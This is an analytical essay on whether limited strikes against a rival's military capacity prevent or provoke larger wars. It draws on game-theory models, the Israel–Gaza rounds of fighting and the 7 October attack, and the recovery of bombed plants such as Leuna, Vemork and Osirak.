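Changing the government's incentives has comparatively little effect. Changing the group's incentives to acquire capacity has more, but it makes either high-capacity terrorism or government attacks more frequent, which Gibilisco calls a "peace-making dilemma". In the table's version of this dilemma, raising the cost of building from 2 to 6 lengthens the time between government attacks from 8.5 to 21 periods, but it also increases the share of time the group is strong from 29% to 71%.

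The government's costs have a far larger effect in the table than in the calibration. Raising the cost of an attack by half lowers the share of high-capacity periods from 53% to 33%. The effect is this large because the example uses round numbers, which are suitable for showing the direction of each effect but not its size in Gaza.

A calibration also assumes that the game is the right model. It can show which costs would produce the observed rocket fire if both sides were playing the cycling equilibrium, but other processes could produce a similar pattern. The dilemma also applies only within that equilibrium. With the same costs, the two sides could in principle settle into deterrence if the group came to believe that the government would attack every time. A government that tolerates much rocket fire before responding, as Inbar and Shamir's doctrine recommends, will struggle to convince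 the group of this.

### Retaliation from day to day

*Deterrence Through Response Curves* (Berman, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) focuses on punishment, which plays no part in Gibilisco's cycles. Berman and colleagues used UN security reports that time each attack to within five minutes, from Hamas's seizure of Gaza in June 2007 to December 2017. They excluded the three major Israeli operations of those years and grouped the remaining attacks into episodes, each ending when 48 hours passed without an attack. Half of the 1,168 episodes lasted less than five hours, and the median pause between episodes was 4.9 days.

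From these episodes they estimated a response curve for each side, which relates the damage the side has just suffered to the damage it is expected to inflict in return. They measured damage in expected casualties, counting each injury as a fifth of a death. Both curves slope upwards, so each side responds more heavily to larger attacks. Both also start above zero, so each side sometimes attacks when it has suffered no damage.

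The curves cross at a low but positive level of violence, with an expected damage of about 0.15 per action for Gaza and 0.015 for Israel. Violence tends to return to this level after either a larger exchange or complete quiet. Berman and colleagues call this incomplete deterrence, meaning that each side's threats prevent large attacks but not small ones.

Neither side retaliates every time. Israel alone attacked in 32% of the episodes, and Gazan groups alone did in 14%. This resembles the randomness in Gibilisco's model, but Berman and colleagues explain it differently. Answering every minor attack may not be worthwhile, and an unpredictable response forces the enemy to keep taking shelter. Their data do not fit the simplest version of the theory, in which each side reacts only to the other's last action, because Gazan groups responded about as strongly to the Israeli action before last as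 to the latest one. Allowing for this barely changes where the curves cross.

Earlier studies of the wider Israeli–Palestinian conflict found that one attack could provoke retaliation for more than a month, which would suggest that revenge kept the fighting going. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, suspect that the method exaggerated how long retaliation lasted. When they added up the Gaza data by day, as the earlier studies had done, Israel's response to an attack appeared to last almost 30 days. Yet 99% of the violent episodes in the same data ended in less than 30 days, and about half ended within a day. Daily totals can make short exchanges look like long ones when several attacks and replies fall on one day, or when one operation runs across several days. A single chain of reprisals therefore seems unlikely to connect major operations years apart.

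The response curves are fairly stable from one episode to the next. If ordinary airstrikes had been wearing down the armed groups, Gazan responses should have weakened as the strikes accumulated. These retaliatory strikes seem to have worked mainly as punishment, and only the major operations resembled "mowing the grass," or periodically weakening the groups.

After each of the three major operations, Gazan groups inflicted less damage for any given amount they had suffered. The change was statistically significant after the 2012 and 2014 operations, but not after the 2008–2009 one. Across all three operations, attacks by Gazan groups fell from 547 in the 30 days before to 258 in the 30 days after, while Israeli attacks rose from 267 to 383.

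This is the best statistical evidence that mowing the grass brought some relief, but Israel launched its operations when rocket fire was unusually heavy, so some of the decline might have come anyway. The finding on missile defence also changed between versions. In their draft of April 2024, the researchers found that Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets, had no effect on the Gazan curve, which they called surprising. In the summary of a later version, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Berman and colleagues report that missile defence made Gazan groups less aggressive, and they do not mention the major operations.

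### Four rounds in Gaza

Israel and Hamas fought four major rounds between 2008 and 2021. The rocket counts below are approximate Israeli figures and include mortar shells. The ranges are for the longest-range rockets the groups fired, and the 2021 range is Hamas's own claim.

| Round | Rockets and mortars fired | Longest range | Time until the next round or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 – January 2009 | 800 | 40 km | 3 years 10 months |
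| November 2012 | 1,500 | 75 km | 19 months |
| Summer 2014 | 4,500 | 160 km | 6 years 8 months |
| May 2021 | 4,300 | 250 km | 2 years 4 months |

The longest interval between the four wars followed the 2014 war, the longest and most destructive of them. If Hamas had simply learned to rebuild faster, the intervals would have become steadily shorter. But the arsenal in Gaza was larger or reached further in each new war. In 2008–2009, Gazan groups fired about 35 rockets and mortars a day at towns in southern Israel. In 2021 they fired nearly 400 a day, and most of the country was within range. Israel had gained years of relative quiet but did not keep the groups' capacity below any fixed level.

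Even in the quieter years between operations, Israel and the Gazan groups exchanged fire every week or so, according to the UN data. Israel also fought shorter rounds, mostly with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Hamas stayed out of the rounds of August 2022 and May 2023, which many Israelis took as a sign that the 2021 operation had deterred it.

People in Gaza suffered most of the harm. Yeini (2022), a study of the law of proportionality, reports that six civilians were killed in Israel in 2014 and around 1,462 in Gaza, and partly attributes the difference to Iron Dome. The UN security reports record 748 civilian deaths for all of 2007 to 2018, about half Yeini's figure for Gaza in 2014 alone, so they are a poor guide to how many of the dead were civilians. The three operations up to 2014 cost the Israeli military about $3.6 billion, and it suffered about 530 casualties.

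According to the New Statesman (2026), Israel's method in Gaza and Lebanon was to retaliate disproportionately, striking civilian infrastructure as well as military threats, to create enough chaos to force an early ceasefire. If so, the operations combined attrition with punishment, and the length of the quiet is not enough to tell whether attrition left Hamas unable to fight again sooner or punishment left it unwilling.

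Before October 2023, observers disagreed about whether this had succeeded. Kirchofer, in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, pointed out that the Gaza border was mostly quiet even though Hamas was still well armed and wanted to destroy Israel. He thought Israel had managed the violence with considerable success for nearly three decades. Tikvah's *How Continuing to “Mow the Grass” Might Lead to Israel’s Reoccupation* (2021), published a month after the fourth round, argued that the strategy might be nearing its end. Each round gained only a few more years, and Israelis might eventually demand lasting security, which, according to the essay, would require reoccupying part or all of Gaza.

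### The attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas broke through the border fence under cover of a rocket barrage. They killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages to Gaza. Berman and colleagues write that documented preparations apparently began in 2021, and that a similar plan had existed in 2014. They suggest that Hamas's leaders had decided by then that a large attack was worth the consequences, and hid this until they were ready. Their reasons are uncertain. Hamas may have feared an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia, or believed that its tunnels would deter or withstand an invasion.

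Gibilisco's model assumes that the government can always see the group investing, which rules out such an attack. Israel could see rocket fire, and by that measure Hamas was quieter than it had been for years. But the attack depended mainly on fighters trained and organised to cross the fence, which a count of rockets does not measure. The quiet on the border also gave Israel a reason to believe the policy was working.

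Many critics concluded that the policy had failed. RAND's *The Failure of Israel’s Gaza Strategy* (2023) reported analyst Raphael Cohen's view that the attack underscored an inevitable and continuing failure. Hammes (2023), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, described the attack as a logical extension of a cycle in which Hamas adapted to each Israeli measure. Hamas dug tunnels when Israel strengthened its defences above ground, then relied more on rockets when Israel moved against the tunnels. After the Iron Dome stopped the rockets, Hamas spent years preparing an attack to defeat both that system and the new border wall.

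On this account, each operation destroyed some of Hamas's capacity, and Hamas learned from it which kinds of capacity Israel could destroy. A rival that learns this way will invest in whatever the attacker cannot see or does not take seriously. Neither Keohane and Zeckhauser's model nor Gibilisco's includes this possibility, since both treat capacity as one quantity that can only rise or fall.

The opposite criticism is that Israel used too little force. Elli Lieberman argues this in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies in May 2025. He counts all four earlier rounds, as well as the attack itself, as failures of deterrence. In his account, Israel relied on the accumulated effect of many limited blows and on Iron Dome to make the rockets bearable, which seemed to demand less than a ground war against Hamas. But limited exchanges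 suited Hamas, whose strategy was to wear Israel down over many years. Hamas did not believe Israel would fight a full ground war because Israel had never shown that it was willing to.

The worked example illustrates part of this argument. A missile shield reduces h, the harm that a strong group does in each period. If h falls from 1 to below 0.4, tolerating the group forever is less bad for the government than a single attack. The government then never attacks, however long the quiet after an attack would last, and the group always builds. A good enough defence can therefore let the group grow unchecked, which is dangerous if it later finds a way around the shield.

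Lieberman's historical evidence is mixed. He credits Israel's ground campaign of 1956 with deterring Egypt for eleven years. He also argues that wars of manoeuvre gradually changed the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began to consider a two-state solution after 1982. But he acknowledges that Israel's much greater victory in 1967 deterred Egypt only briefly. He counts the Lebanon war of 2006 as a success against Hezbollah, but Hezbollah then built a far larger rocket arsenal and began firing on Israel the day after Hamas's attack in October 2023. He also warns that a ground war can overextend the attacker and lead to another war of attrition, so the attacker must know when to stop.

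Enemies do not always read restraint as weakness. Levine and Ohanian, in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, model a small attack that may lead to a larger one, when the attacker is unsure how strong the defender is. The model has one equilibrium in which letting the small attack pass is a sign of strength, and another in which it is, more intuitively, a sign of weakness, but deterrence fails anyway. They apply the model to Israel and Hamas, among other cases. If they are right, harsher retaliation for each rocket would not necessarily have made Israel look more determined.

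Hammes and Lieberman both think that limited operations left Hamas able and willing to attack, but they disagree about whether a larger operation would have changed that. Part of the disagreement over limited operations comes from different standards of success. Inbar and Shamir expected only temporary quiet, and Israel got nearly seven years of it after 2014. Lieberman counts any later round of fighting as a failure, and no policy of limited strikes could meet that standard.

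Even the more modest standard is seriously flawed because it measures only the average level of violence. A policy can do well for fifteen years and still leave the state exposed to one attack that does far more damage than all the rockets did. The Gaza record contains only one such attack, so nobody can say how often this kind of policy is likely to end in one.

A larger war sooner would also have harmed civilians. After 7 October, Israel fought the long ground war it had avoided in earlier rounds. Crawford (2025) reported that two years later about 90% of Gaza's population had been forced to move at least once, and half a million people faced the worst level of food insecurity. Anyone who argues that Israel should have fought such a war in 2009 or 2014 has to weigh this kind of harm against whatever the war might have prevented.

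## Do cheap limited strikes prevent a larger war or invite one?

A government may want to avoid a ground war as destructive as the one in Gaza but still refuse to let its rival grow stronger. Limited strikes offer a middle course, though many scholars and officials fear that small attacks lead to big wars through miscalculation. In *Hassling*, the political scientist Peter Schram (2021) finds that "hassling" a rising state, or weakening it through low-level conflict, can instead avert a preventive war and spare both sides the damage.

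Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, such as a disputed territory. If they fought today, the weaker state would have a 30% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. The stronger state can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war now. But the weaker state has a program that will raise its chance of winning to 60%. It could then demand 60 − 10 = 50, the amount it would expect from a war at that point, leaving the stronger state with 50. Since the weaker state cannot credibly promise to ask for less, the stronger state attacks before the program succeeds.

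The stronger state would accept growth by its rival of up to 20 points, which equals the two sides' combined losses from a war. Suppose it can halve that growth, from 30 points to 15, with a limited strike, at a loss of 1 point to itself. The rival can then demand only 35, so the striker keeps 65, or 64 after subtracting that loss. The rival also does better than it would in a war, from which it could have expected only 20.

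### When the rival resumes building

If the rival resumes building, it can still gain the missing 15 points without provoking a war, although the striker would have gone to war over the same total gain made in one step. The striker would now have only a 55% chance of winning, so a war is worth 45 to it, less than the 50 it would have left if it accepted the rest of the growth.

To stop this, the striker has to attack again each time the rival recovers. At the start, striking is better than war only if the striker loses less than 5 over the whole series, the difference between the 65 it keeps and the 60 it could expect from war. At a 5% discount rate, the loss from an endless series stays below 5 only if the rival takes about four and a half years or more to recover. If the rival recovers in two years, the striker loses about 10.5. A state that had foreseen this would have gone to war at the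 start, but one that had not will keep striking, because it would lose 15 by giving up. A government that overestimates the recovery time can therefore end up with a policy it would not have chosen.

Schram applies his theory to Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Much larger wars followed in Iraq and Ukraine, though Russia's full-scale invasion came after Schram's article appeared. Limited force may have postponed these wars, but that is hard to check.

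*Hassling as Money Burning* gives a different reason why low-level conflict might keep the peace. If raids and sabotage would continue even after a decisive war, the winner would gain less from it, so the war is less tempting.

### How better strikes can leave the striker worse off

A rival decides how much to build with the striker's likely response in mind. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models that decision when the rival is unsure how good the striker is at limited strikes. The rival can observe only part of this ability. In 2007, for example, Syria knew that Israel had bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and could see what aircraft Israel had. But Syria probably did not know that Israel could disable Syrian air defences with a cyberattack, or whether Israel would be willing to do so.

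In the model, the rival chooses how much growth to attempt. The striker then accepts it, cuts it back with limited strikes or goes to war. Each further point of growth costs more to remove than the last, so removing h points costs h²/F, where F measures the striker's ability. The striker does best by removing F/2 points, which leaves it F/4 better off than if it had accepted the growth. It therefore goes to war only over growth greater than

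combined cost of war + F/4

A more capable striker tolerates more growth in a rival's program before going to war because it has an easier way to deal with that growth. The rival would like to build right up to the striker's limit, but it does not know how capable the striker is. It can avoid war altogether by building only as much as a less capable striker would tolerate, or it can build up to a more capable striker's limit and risk war if the striker turns out to be less capable.

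The table rescales Schram's two numerical examples so that the prize is worth 100. In both examples, a war costs the two sides a total of 50, and the striker's public ability improves.

| | Predictable striker: before | Predictable striker: after | Emboldened rival: before | Emboldened rival: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth the rival attempts | 62.5 | 70 | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| Chance of war | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
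| Less able striker's payoff | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| More able striker's payoff | 52.5 | 47.5 | 45 | 40 |
| Rival's average payoff | 35 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 24 |

In the predictability example, the rival starts out cautious because it might be facing the less able striker, which would go to war over more growth. The more able striker benefits from this caution. The improvement makes the two kinds of striker more alike, so the rival can build more without risking war. The rival's average payoff falls as well, because the two sides lose more of the prize to strikes.

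In the emboldening example, the improvement mostly helps the more able kind of striker, which the rival has an 80% chance of facing. Before the improvement, the rival could attempt only five more points of growth by risking war, so it held back. Now it can attempt 17.5 more points, so it takes the risk. It has a 20% chance of facing the less able striker, which leads to a war that would not have happened without the improvement.

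Better strikes do not always backfire in this way. Schram finds that a striker never loses by improving an ability its rival cannot see. He also finds no deterrence failure, as he defines it, if the improvement also raises how well the striker could expect to do in a decisive war. If strikes become good enough to destroy any program with almost no losses or expense, the rival may stop building.

Schram sees the predictability effect in the Cold War. Both superpowers expanded their covert services, so each could seize an advantage abroad and expect only a covert response. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, for example, the United States armed Afghan rebels. But the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly, as the more hopeful theory of limited conflict would predict.

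### Saddam Hussein's gamble

Schram uses the emboldening effect to explain why Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out of Iraq. Saddam had little nuclear, chemical or biological weaponry to hide, and he knew from the Gulf War that his army could not stop an American invasion. Schram argues that he also remembered Operation Desert Fox in 1998, which had shown that the United States was able and willing to respond with limited strikes. Saddam therefore expected more bombing and thought an invasion unlikely. If the Americans had been worse at bombing, he might have feared an invasion more and been more open.

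Schram treats Iraq's secrecy about its arms as itself the growth in its power, because inspectors would have recorded the extent and location of those arms, and an enemy could have used that information.

After his capture, Saddam told the FBI agent George Piro that he had refused inspections mainly because they might reveal Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. He said Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, which he considered less of a threat than exposing those weaknesses. A prisoner may have reasons to shade his story, but an adviser also told Saddam in a recorded conversation that the Americans would use air strikes instead of sending troops because of their horrific experience in Somalia.

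This is good evidence that Saddam expected bombing rather than an invasion, but weaker evidence that American skill at bombing was the reason. The adviser's remark about Somalia suggests he thought Washington feared a ground war, however good its aircraft were. Saddam would also have worried about Iran without Desert Fox.

The timing only partly fits the model. Iraq was already obstructing the inspectors before Desert Fox, although earlier American strikes could have taught Saddam the same lesson. In November 2002, with an invasion looming, he let the inspectors return, which supports Schram's claim that he took the threat of war more seriously than the threat of bombing. But in the model the rival provokes a war by building too much, whereas the United States invaded after Saddam had partly given in.

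A simpler explanation is that Saddam formed his expectations in the 1990s, before the attacks of September 2001 changed American opinion. Schram acknowledges that no one can know how Saddam would have behaved if the United States had lacked the technology for Desert Fox.

### When the striker is unsure how far the program has got

In Schram's model, the striker can see how much the rival is building. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a striker that has only occasional and imperfect evidence. Unless the two states reach a deal, the striker watches the program and attacks when a nuclear weapon seems imminent. Because chance determines when the program advances and when the striker finds out, the rival may get the bomb by surprise, or the striker may start a war over a program that was not close to success.

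In the fuller version of the model, the program has to pass through an early stage and a late one. The striker attacks as soon as it learns that the program has reached the late stage, but it may also attack after hearing nothing for long enough. Suppose that each year the program has a 20% chance of reaching the late stage and, once there, a 10% chance of producing a weapon. Under Bas and Coe's formula, a striker that has had no news should put the chance that the program has reached the late stage at 18% after one year, 59% after five, and 80% after ten. If the striker attacks after five years without news, there is a 41% chance that the program is still in the early stage.

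Silence is less alarming when the late stage is usually short, because a program that had reached it would probably have produced a weapon by now. If the two probabilities in the example are swapped, the estimate never rises above 44%.

In this model, an attack is a war that ends the game. A successful limited strike would instead return the program to the early stage, and the striker's estimate would start rising again from near zero. This assumes the striker knows what it hit and can keep watching the program.

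Bas and Coe warn that efforts to delay a program or monitor it more closely may encourage proliferation. The simplest version of the model shows part of the reason. In it, the striker goes to war immediately if the program is likely enough to succeed soon. Slowing the program makes success less likely in any one year, so a war may no longer be worthwhile, and the rival can keep building without provoking one. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that a policy meant to discourage one state may encourage another, so governments should judge its effect on each.

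Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a nuclear program is more likely when the program is rudimentary or close to success than when it is in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a rival that expects one will refuse an early deal. If they are right, a strike that sets a nearly finished program back to the middle of its development may delay the weapon but also remove an opportunity to negotiate.

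### What keeps limited strikes limited

Schram cites Coe's *Containing Rogues* (2018), a theory of why states arm unequally, and his own work on hassling as showing that low-level conflict can replace preventive war with smaller losses. This holds only while the total losses from that conflict stay below those of a war, which is easiest when the program is visible and slow to rebuild. The rival must also prefer losing part of its program to fighting a war.

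The striker's threat of war has to remain believable too. If a government funds precision weapons at the expense of the ground forces it would need to invade and occupy a rival, the rival has less reason to fear an invasion. It may then expand its program, expecting only another limited strike.

The models leave out some important dangers. In Schram's model, war results from deliberate choices, and the rival cannot respond to a limited strike with one of its own. In reality, either side could misread a raid or hit something by mistake, and retaliation could kill enough people to make restraint politically impossible.

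His model also covers only one round. Repetition would probably make the striker more predictable, because each attack reveals some of the striker's ability and shows that it stopped short of war. Israel's 2007 raid, for example, revealed the cyberattack that helped it succeed. A striker could preserve some uncertainty by varying its response, but the rival might then misjudge how much the striker would tolerate.

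### Preventive war in the laboratory

Wars between states differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one condition. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tried to isolate such effects with a bargaining game. They recruited 470 students in China for seven versions of the game, each lasting 20 rounds.

In each round, a rising player and a declining player divided 10 tokens in a first stage and another 10 in a second. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. In the baseline version, a fight cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but 30% in the second.

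Fighting in the first stage therefore earned the declining player 16 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens at that point and would have little reason to offer any more later. A declining player who cared only about average winnings should always have fought immediately, but participants in that role did so only 56.6% of the time.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Fights in the first stage |
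|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's early chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise for the second stage is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| A fight costs each player 9 | Peace | 26.8% |
| A fight costs each player 1 | War | 71.8% |

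The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effects when the researchers changed the shift in power, the cost of fighting or the ability to make binding promises. It predicted less well whether people would fight at all. Binding promises could have prevented every war, but in 42% of cases the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from fighting.

Messages roughly halved the number of fights, although in theory they should have made no difference because the players could not enforce any agreement. Many pairs seem to have agreed on an equal split, with the rising player giving up all 10 tokens in the first stage or 5 in each. A formal but non-binding announcement of the second offer had no detectable effect.

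When fighting was costly, it almost disappeared in the later rounds, once rising players had learned to offer all 10 tokens at the start. Declining players often rejected offers of 8 or 9 tokens, even though a fight was worth only 7 to them, apparently because they wanted an equal share. When fighting was cheap, generous offers did little to prevent it, and declining players still fought 65% of the time after receiving the largest possible first offer.

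An experiment like this can show whether people understand the commitment problem and how they respond when one condition changes, but not how often governments would go to war. The students earned about $10 on average and knew the exact odds. Governments are organisations that face domestic pressure and may misjudge their own strength and the enemy's. Abbink and colleagues themselves caution that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing millions of lives in a war between nuclear powers.

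The game also had no limited strikes, since every fight decided the whole round. The version closest to a standing strike policy had the same players meet repeatedly, so they had to deal with each other again after a fight. Repeated contact reduced fighting on average, but pairs that had fought in earlier rounds were more likely to fight again. One fight may have led to another, or some pairs may have been more hostile from the start.

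## How quickly did bombed plants and laboratories recover before 2025?

In the earlier arithmetic, repeated strikes cost less than a decisive war only if the rival's program took about two years or more to recover. Before 2025, struck programs took from a few months to more than a decade to recover, and some never did. These times depend partly on what counts as recovery. A factory may restart within days of a raid but need months to regain its old output, and a government that loses a plant for good may reach the same goal another way.

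| Target | Main loss | Recovery | Later attacks | What became of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuna, German fuel plant, 1944–45 | Utilities more than core equipment | Restarted in 2 to 10 days after early raids, but never regained full output | 21 | Averaged 9% of capacity until the war's end |
| Vemork, heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1943–44 | Production cells and stock | A few months after the first sabotage | Bombing, then the sinking of a ferry | Germany abandoned the site |
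| Osirak, Iraqi reactor, 1981 | One reactor, not yet running | Reactor never rebuilt; material for a first bomb expected 12 to 14 years after the raid | None by Israel; American bombing of other sites in 1991 | Grew, went into hiding and changed method |
| Al-Kibar, Syrian reactor, 2007 | One reactor, not yet running | Never rebuilt | None | Stopped, as far as anyone knows |
| Natanz, Iranian enrichment plant, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges | Months | Further releases of the same computer worm | Grew |

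### The fuel plant at Leuna

Leuna, in eastern Germany, was the largest of the synthetic fuel plants that supplied the German armed forces in the Second World War. These plants supplied all of Germany's aviation fuel, and American bombers began a campaign against them in May 1944. The account of Leuna in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) is based on the plant's records and interviews with its officials.

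| Attacks in 1944 | Time until production resumed | Highest output afterwards, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About 10 days | Partial production |
| 28 May | 6 days | 75% in early July |
| 7 July | 2 days | 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | 3 days | 35% on 27 July |
| Seven attacks from 28 July to 7 October | 7 days after the last | 28% on 20 November |

Several thousand workers repaired Leuna and usually had it running again within days, but its output reached a lower peak each time because the bombers came back before they had finished. The first five attacks were 16, 40, 13 and 8 days apart. Leuna recovered best during the 40-day gap, when the bombers were supporting the Normandy landings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell*, it never produced at that level again.

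The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, with 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs. Bad weather spoiled most of the six heavy attacks in November and December, yet by January workers had restored only 15% of capacity. From the first attack to the end of the war, output averaged 9% of capacity.

Kelly (2023), in *The United States Army Air Force Bombing Campaign*, used German, American and British archives to study the campaign from the ground. He found that the raids on the Leuna fuel plant eventually left workers unable to keep the utilities repaired, but did not seriously damage the core production equipment. If the raids had stopped, Leuna could probably have returned to something like full output.

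American bombers hit a synthetic rubber plant at Hüls in June 1943, and it closed for a month. It was back to 72% of capacity after three months and to full production after seven. Its output fell sharply again only in the summer of 1944, when raids on nearby fuel plants cut off the gas it ran on.

### When the bombers could not return

The ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt recovered because the attacker had to stay away. American bombers badly damaged them in August 1943, and output in September was 35% of its earlier level. But the Americans lost 36 of the 200 bombers in that raid and 62 of 228 in a second raid in October. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

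During the pause, Germany appointed an official with first claim on workers and materials, spread production over more sites, redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing and drew on its stocks. Most of the machine tools had survived, even where the buildings were destroyed. Despite further raids, bearing output had returned to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

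German aircraft factories recovered even faster. In one week of late February 1944, the Americans dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, yet in March the German air force accepted more new aircraft than it had in January. The industry had much unused capacity, and its managers split production into small units that bombers struggled to hit.

Germany tried the same methods with fuel. It put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairs and gave him as many as 350,000 workers. But the fuel plants were huge, interconnected complexes that he could not easily break up, and the dispersed and underground plants meant to replace them were unfinished when the war ended. Output from the synthetic plants fell from about 310,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 in September 1944.

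The fuel campaign is probably the best evidence that repeated strikes can hold down a program that recovers quickly, but few states could copy it in peacetime. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* counts 651 attacks on oil targets in a year. The Allies were already fighting a total war, so further raids did not risk starting one. They also only had to suppress the plants until their armies arrived.

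German workers reportedly had a saying: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." They kept rebuilding because Germany was so short of fuel that a few days of production were worth having, even if another raid was certain to follow. A rival with a similarly urgent need may keep rebuilding under attacks frequent enough to deter a less desperate one.

### Heavy water at Vemork

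Germany's wartime nuclear researchers needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows down neutrons in a reactor. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans had the plant producing it again within a few months.

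In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the heavy water plant in Norway. This set production back by a few months, according to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Because of the attacks, Germany decided to move the heavy water and related equipment out of Norway, but in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them across a lake.

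A few men with explosives had delayed production about as long as a fleet of bombers did. The last attack worked because the Germans had moved their most valuable stock from a defended building onto an ordinary ferry. Dispersal and relocation usually protect a program, but equipment is vulnerable in transit.

Vemork was also a rare case because Germany could not turn to another supplier of heavy water. Even so, the attacks may not have delayed a German bomb by much, because German officials had decided by the summer of 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project. The loss of heavy water mainly held up research on a first working reactor.

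### Did the Osirak raid buy Iraq's enemies a decade?

In June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new reactor, but France declined to build one. Iraq secretly began work on a replacement in 1985 but never got beyond theoretical studies.

The raid clearly eliminated the reactor, but its effect on Iraq's chances of building a bomb is much less clear. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that it had delayed the program by as much as 15 years. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, later wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* called that claim misleading at best.

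The analyst Jeremy Tamsett offers a more careful defence. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which its engineers could not master. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, replies that Iraq would have had no bomb by then anyway. Osirak was poorly designed for making plutonium. Estimates of how much it could produce a year were about 1 kilogram from the CIA, 2 from Iraq, 4 from France and 8 from Israel. Since even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, a first bomb would have taken about five years by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by Israel's.

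All these estimates assume that Iraq could have escaped notice. To produce enough plutonium for one bomb, it would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, visited regularly. The reactor would also have used up fuel unusually fast, and France could have stopped supplying more. By 1991, Iraqi scientists had still not solved several problems of bomb design that they would have faced whether the bomb used plutonium or uranium.

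Reiter's last point is hard to rebut, because if the design work was unfinished in 1991, the lack of a bomb that year is weak evidence that the raid caused a delay. His confidence in the inspections is more debatable, since Iraq later hid a large program from inspectors for years. But hiding a separate site is easier than hiding work from technicians stationed where it takes place.

### How Iraq's program grew

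Reiter reports that after the raid on Osirak, the Iraqi nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein released the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and Jafar eventually ran the program. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the real work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught Iraqi officials to scatter and disguise their plants, and to construct buildings whose walls would blow away in an explosion, leaving a frame on which they could quickly rebuild.

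*Revisiting Osirak*, a history of the Iraqi program by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on new Iraqi sources. It concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Her 2011 article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, calls Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapon "both directionless and disorganized".

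*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), an International Security policy brief based on the same research, says Osirak was meant to give Iraq the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that was not subject to inspections. If so, Israel destroyed a training site, but Iraq kept the scientists who would have used it.

The raid was not the only cause of the growth after 1981. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and might have expanded its program anyway. Enrichment also takes far more people and money than buying a finished reactor, so part of the $10 billion is a cost the raid imposed on Iraq. Tamsett similarly says that enrichment consumed resources Iraq could have spent on secret reactors.

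The sources also disagree on what Iraq was doing before the raid. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear weapons, reports that Iraqi scientists unanimously denied that Osirak was part of a secret weapons program. But Reiter quotes Saddam saying in 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. The account of that order comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, whom several colleagues and a former inspector have accused of exaggerating his own role.

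In 1990, Jafar expected a plant of 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. By these estimates, Iraq would have had enough material for its first bomb 12 to 14 years after the raid. That is a long recovery, but Israel could not have timed another strike by it because Iraq had hidden the new program so well. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 but missed some because nobody on their side knew where they were.

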